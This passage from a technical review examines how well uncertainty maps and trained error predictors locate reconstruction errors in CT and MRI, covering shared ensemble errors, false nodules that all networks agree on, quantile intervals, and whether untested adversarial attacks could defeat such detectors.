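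In the foreground of the 15 scenes, the shared part made up a median of 89% of the squared error for the ensemble of five and 93.5% for three independent fits of the Gaussian-density model. These figures slightly overstate the error the reconstructions have in common, because averaging does not fully remove each reconstruction's own error. If the five ensemble members' errors were independent with zero mean, the measured shared part would still be 20%. Correcting for this lowers the 89% to about 86%.

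The reconstructions all used the same 25 views with the same noise, the same kind of blob and the same penalty on rough images. The modified diffusion method that Barba and colleagues tested on walnuts had a similar problem, with about 93% of its squared error shared by all samples.

An uncertainty map can still be useful when much of the error is shared between fits. If three voxels have shared errors of 10, 20 and 30 and spreads of 1, 2 and 3, the spread is far too small but still ranks the voxels perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the Gaussian-density map with each part of the error separately. Its rank correlation was 0.43 with the spread between independent fits, but only 0.10 with their shared error. The map does predict where another fit would give a different answer, but most of the error is elsewhere.

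Uncertainty maps based on the spread between diffusion samples did better, with a median foreground correlation of 0.38 with the error of the samples' average on eight human CT volumes. When Zhao and colleagues compared the same maps with the errors of the Gaussian reconstruction, the correlation fell to 0.18. An uncertainty map from one method is therefore a poor guide to another method's errors, even for the same scan.

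### A hallucination that every network learned

The five reconstructions used no training images, so the 89% figure doesn't apply to trained networks. The identity still applies because it is algebraic and holds for any set of images. Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on learned hallucinations, so applying it to them is an inference from the algebra.

Suppose five networks reconstruct the same scan, and some of them add a false nodule 100 HU brighter than its surroundings:

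| Networks that add the nodule | Nodule in the average image | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20 HU | 40 HU |
| 3 of 5 | 60 HU | 49 HU |
| 4 of 5 | 80 HU | 40 HU |
| 5 of 5 | 100 HU | 0 HU |

The ensemble gives a clear warning as long as at least one of the five networks disagrees. When all five add the nodule, the warning disappears and the false nodule looks most convincing. The warning also disappears when all five erase a real nodule.

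Training on the same images makes such agreement more likely. In the two-pixel example with equal numbers of (2,0) and (0,2), every network that minimises the squared error outputs (1,1), whatever its starting weights, so the spread is zero although both pixels are wrong. In a more realistic case, Iagaru and colleagues blended a pineal cyst into a brain scan, and the network left it out. Other networks trained on the same public scans would probably leave it out too.

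Ensemble members that differ in more than their starting weights should share fewer errors. A developer could train them on data from different hospitals, give them different designs or include a classical method. All the members would still use the same sinogram, so they could all miss a detail in the null space.

Interval widths, variance outputs and quantiles don't depend on disagreement, so the identity doesn't limit them in the same way. They can still fail on scans unlike the training data.

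### Predicting the error directly

Zhao and colleagues' response was to train a model on the errors themselves. Hu and colleagues had already done this for MRI in 2021. The CT model receives 55 numbers for each voxel:

| Inputs | Count | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Image and geometry | 35 | Brightness, local averages and variation, gradients, distance to edges, position in the scanner |
| Uncertainty | 6 | The map σ and its local averages, variation and gradient |
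| Comparison with other methods | 11 | Differences from three classical reconstructions made from the same views |
| Residual | 3 | The mismatch with the measurements, projected back into the volume |

The classical methods are FDK (the version of FBP for cone-shaped beams), the iterative method SART, and ASD-POCS. The predictor is a series of up to 1,200 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from 80,000 foreground voxels per training scene.

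Zhao and colleagues train the model to predict the logarithm of the error shared by three independent reconstructions. They rescale this target to have the same average and variation in every scan, so the model learns which voxels in a scan have the largest errors but not whether the scan as a whole is good or bad.

These are the average results in the foreground, on scenes that the model had not seen (a lower AUSE is better):

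| Score | Rank correlation | AUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty map σ alone | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Difference from ASD-POCS, no training | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Trained on image and geometry only | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Trained on everything except uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Trained on all 55 inputs | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The full model beat the one with only image and geometry inputs in all 15 scenes, but about three quarters of the gain from 0.14 to 0.40 comes from those inputs, which contain no uncertainty estimate and don't use the measurements directly. A model with only these inputs can learn where the method usually goes wrong, presumably at edges and in fine texture. But it can't recognise a convincing hallucination, because a false nodule that looks exactly like a real one in the same place has the same brightness, edges and surroundings, and so gets the same score.

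The comparison and residual inputs are more promising for that purpose because they bring in outside evidence. In a single-run comparison, adding both raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.39. Adding the uncertainty inputs after that raised it by less than 0.01.

The difference from the ASD-POCS image, which requires no training, ranked errors better than the uncertainty map. Buğday and colleagues had no success comparing MRI networks with total variation, but they were looking for attacks and reduced each comparison to one number per image. A voxel-by-voxel difference keeps the location of each discrepancy. However, it can't show which of the two images is wrong, and if the classical method also misses a lesion, the images won't differ there.

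Training on shared errors instead of the error of a single reconstruction barely changed the ranking (0.001). This is expected if about nine tenths of the squared error is shared, because the two targets are then nearly the same.

For human scans, Zhao and colleagues averaged the rankings from the decision trees and a 3D U-Net. They added ten human volumes to the training data and tested the combined predictor on eight other people. Its median foreground correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.07 for the uncertainty map. By the same rough conversion as before, the predictor orders two random voxels correctly 70% of the time and the map 52%. Without the ten human volumes, the predictor's correlation was 0.48. On eight further people it was 0.54, against 0.05 for the map, though Zhao and colleagues already knew the earlier results when they ran this test.

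All the human projections were simulated from existing CT volumes, with the same geometry and noise settings for training and testing. A real scanner would add errors that the predictor has never seen. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how the predictor performs on these scans with only the image and geometry inputs, so it's unclear how much the other inputs contributed to the 0.57.

In a small test on real measurements of a pine specimen, a seashell and a walnut, an earlier version of the predictor, without the residual inputs, reached 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the uncertainty map. The reference was an FDK image from 721 views, which has errors of its own. That version also worked on neural attenuation fields, in which a small neural network represents a single object. It reached 0.46 on three scenes, compared with 0.17 for the spread of an ensemble, so the weakness of spread isn't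 limited to blobs.

These tests all concern ordinary reconstruction errors. None uses inserted lesions or adversarial inputs, and none separates hallucinations from blur. Zhao and colleagues say that any benefit for lesion detection still needs testing.

### Weaker and stronger results in MRI

Prostate MRI shows the same pattern as CT. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2026 study of accelerated prostate scans found much weaker correlations between uncertainty and error inside the prostate than across the whole slice. In *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen found that quality scores for the whole image can hide damage in the regions that matter for diagnosis.

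Yet the thesis also found uncertainty maps useful for flagging scans that may need another look. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a map's overall level can rise on a bad scan even if its bright spots are in the wrong places. Similarly, dropout could detect unfamiliar scans without locating what was unfamiliar in them.

*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The team left a trained E2E-VarNet unchanged and added two U-Nets that take its finished image and predict the lower and upper ends of an interval. The U-Nets learn by quantile regression from true images, and conformal calibration then rescales the intervals. With a quarter of the usual data, interval width had a Pearson correlation with the error of 0.91 on brain scans and 0.80 on knee scans. The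 rank correlations were 0.76 and 0.72.

These numbers aren't comparable with the CT results. Giannakopoulos and colleagues blurred both maps with a Gaussian filter two pixels wide before correlating them, which reduces independent pixel noise about sevenfold. Blurring is reasonable if the aim is to find bad areas instead of bad pixels, but it raises the correlation. They also don't describe masking out the air around the head or knee.

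They did compute correlations within 100 small patches per image and average them, which limits the effect of large-scale contrast. For brains at the same acceleration, the average rank correlation within patches was 0.79, which is good evidence that the map also follows errors locally. However, patches of air count as much in the average as patches of brain, and a patch across the edge of the head contains both.

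The design of the intervals may also contribute to the correlation. Each U-Net outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the distance from the image to the bound is that number times the reconstruction's brightness. Dark pixels therefore always get narrow intervals. If MRI errors tend to be larger in bright tissue, part of the correlation comes from this multiplication, and image brightness would have been a useful baseline.

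The same multiplication could hide an erased structure. With the calibration factor of 1.54 for these brain scans, the upper bound is at most 2.54 times the reconstructed brightness. If the network reduces a structure's brightness from 100 to 20, the upper bound is at most 51. The interval then misses the true value of 100, yet the map shows it as narrow.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues compared their method with a single U-Net that predicts the size of the error directly. The U-Net did worse, with a Pearson correlation of 0.69 on brains and 0.24 on knees. They attribute the knee result to the small calibration set of 50 volumes, but calibration multiplies the whole map by one number, which can't change a correlation within an image. The smaller training set (973 knee volumes, against 4,469 for brains) is a more plausible cause.

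In the example images, the quantile maps were brighter at brain lesions, where the errors were also larger. Like the CT error predictor, the method learns from true images, so it isn't limited by agreement between networks. But its only input is the finished image. If the reconstruction has replaced a lesion with normal-looking tissue, that image may contain nothing to trigger a warning.

Sampling can also work well with classical models. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) reports that its uncertainty maps correlate well with the errors, and that the correlation is stronger for a total variation prior than for a wavelet prior. Both uncertainty and error were higher in scans with less data. This helps to compare scans but doesn't show where in a scan the errors are.

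*How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (2025) questions measuring uncertainty voxel by voxel, because the variance of separate voxels doesn't represent connected structures. It outlines the anatomy in each image of an ensemble and measures how much the shapes and volumes differ. A doctor could interpret a difference in a structure's volume more easily than a difference in brightness. The method still relies on disagreement between the images, so it would miss an error in shape that they all share.

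### Attackers who know about the detector

So far, this section has covered only unintentional errors. Researchers have built many detectors for adversarial inputs to image classifiers, but attackers who knew how the detectors worked have repeatedly evaded them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) shows that adversarial attacks can also target the uncertainty estimate itself in classification and segmentation. Because of this history, Buğday and colleagues want detectors with provable worst-case performance.

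*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiology classifiers that changes the input slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. The paper claims that an attacker can't adapt to it. That would be an exception, since attackers have generally been able to adapt to detectors, and one team's failure to construct an attack is weak evidence that nobody else could. The detector also checks a diagnosis rather than a reconstructed image.

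No reconstruction study appears to have tested an uncertainty map against an attacker who knew about the map. Macdonald and colleagues computed their maps after creating the adversarial inputs, so the attack was not designed to keep the uncertainty low. Gandikota and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the reconstruction method but did not include a detector. Buğday and colleagues tested detection scores, but their attack did not account for them.

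An ensemble could be tested with perturbations that push all its members in the same direction. Under the shared-error identity, these increase the error without increasing the spread. Such perturbations seem possible, because Ning and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one denoiser also degraded others with quite different designs.

A comparison with a classical reconstruction might be harder to evade, since the attacker would have to alter both images in the same way. Gandikota and colleagues' localized attacks changed the nodule in every method's reconstruction, but used a separate perturbation for each method. Whether a single perturbation could make a network and a classical method show the same false nodule remains untested.
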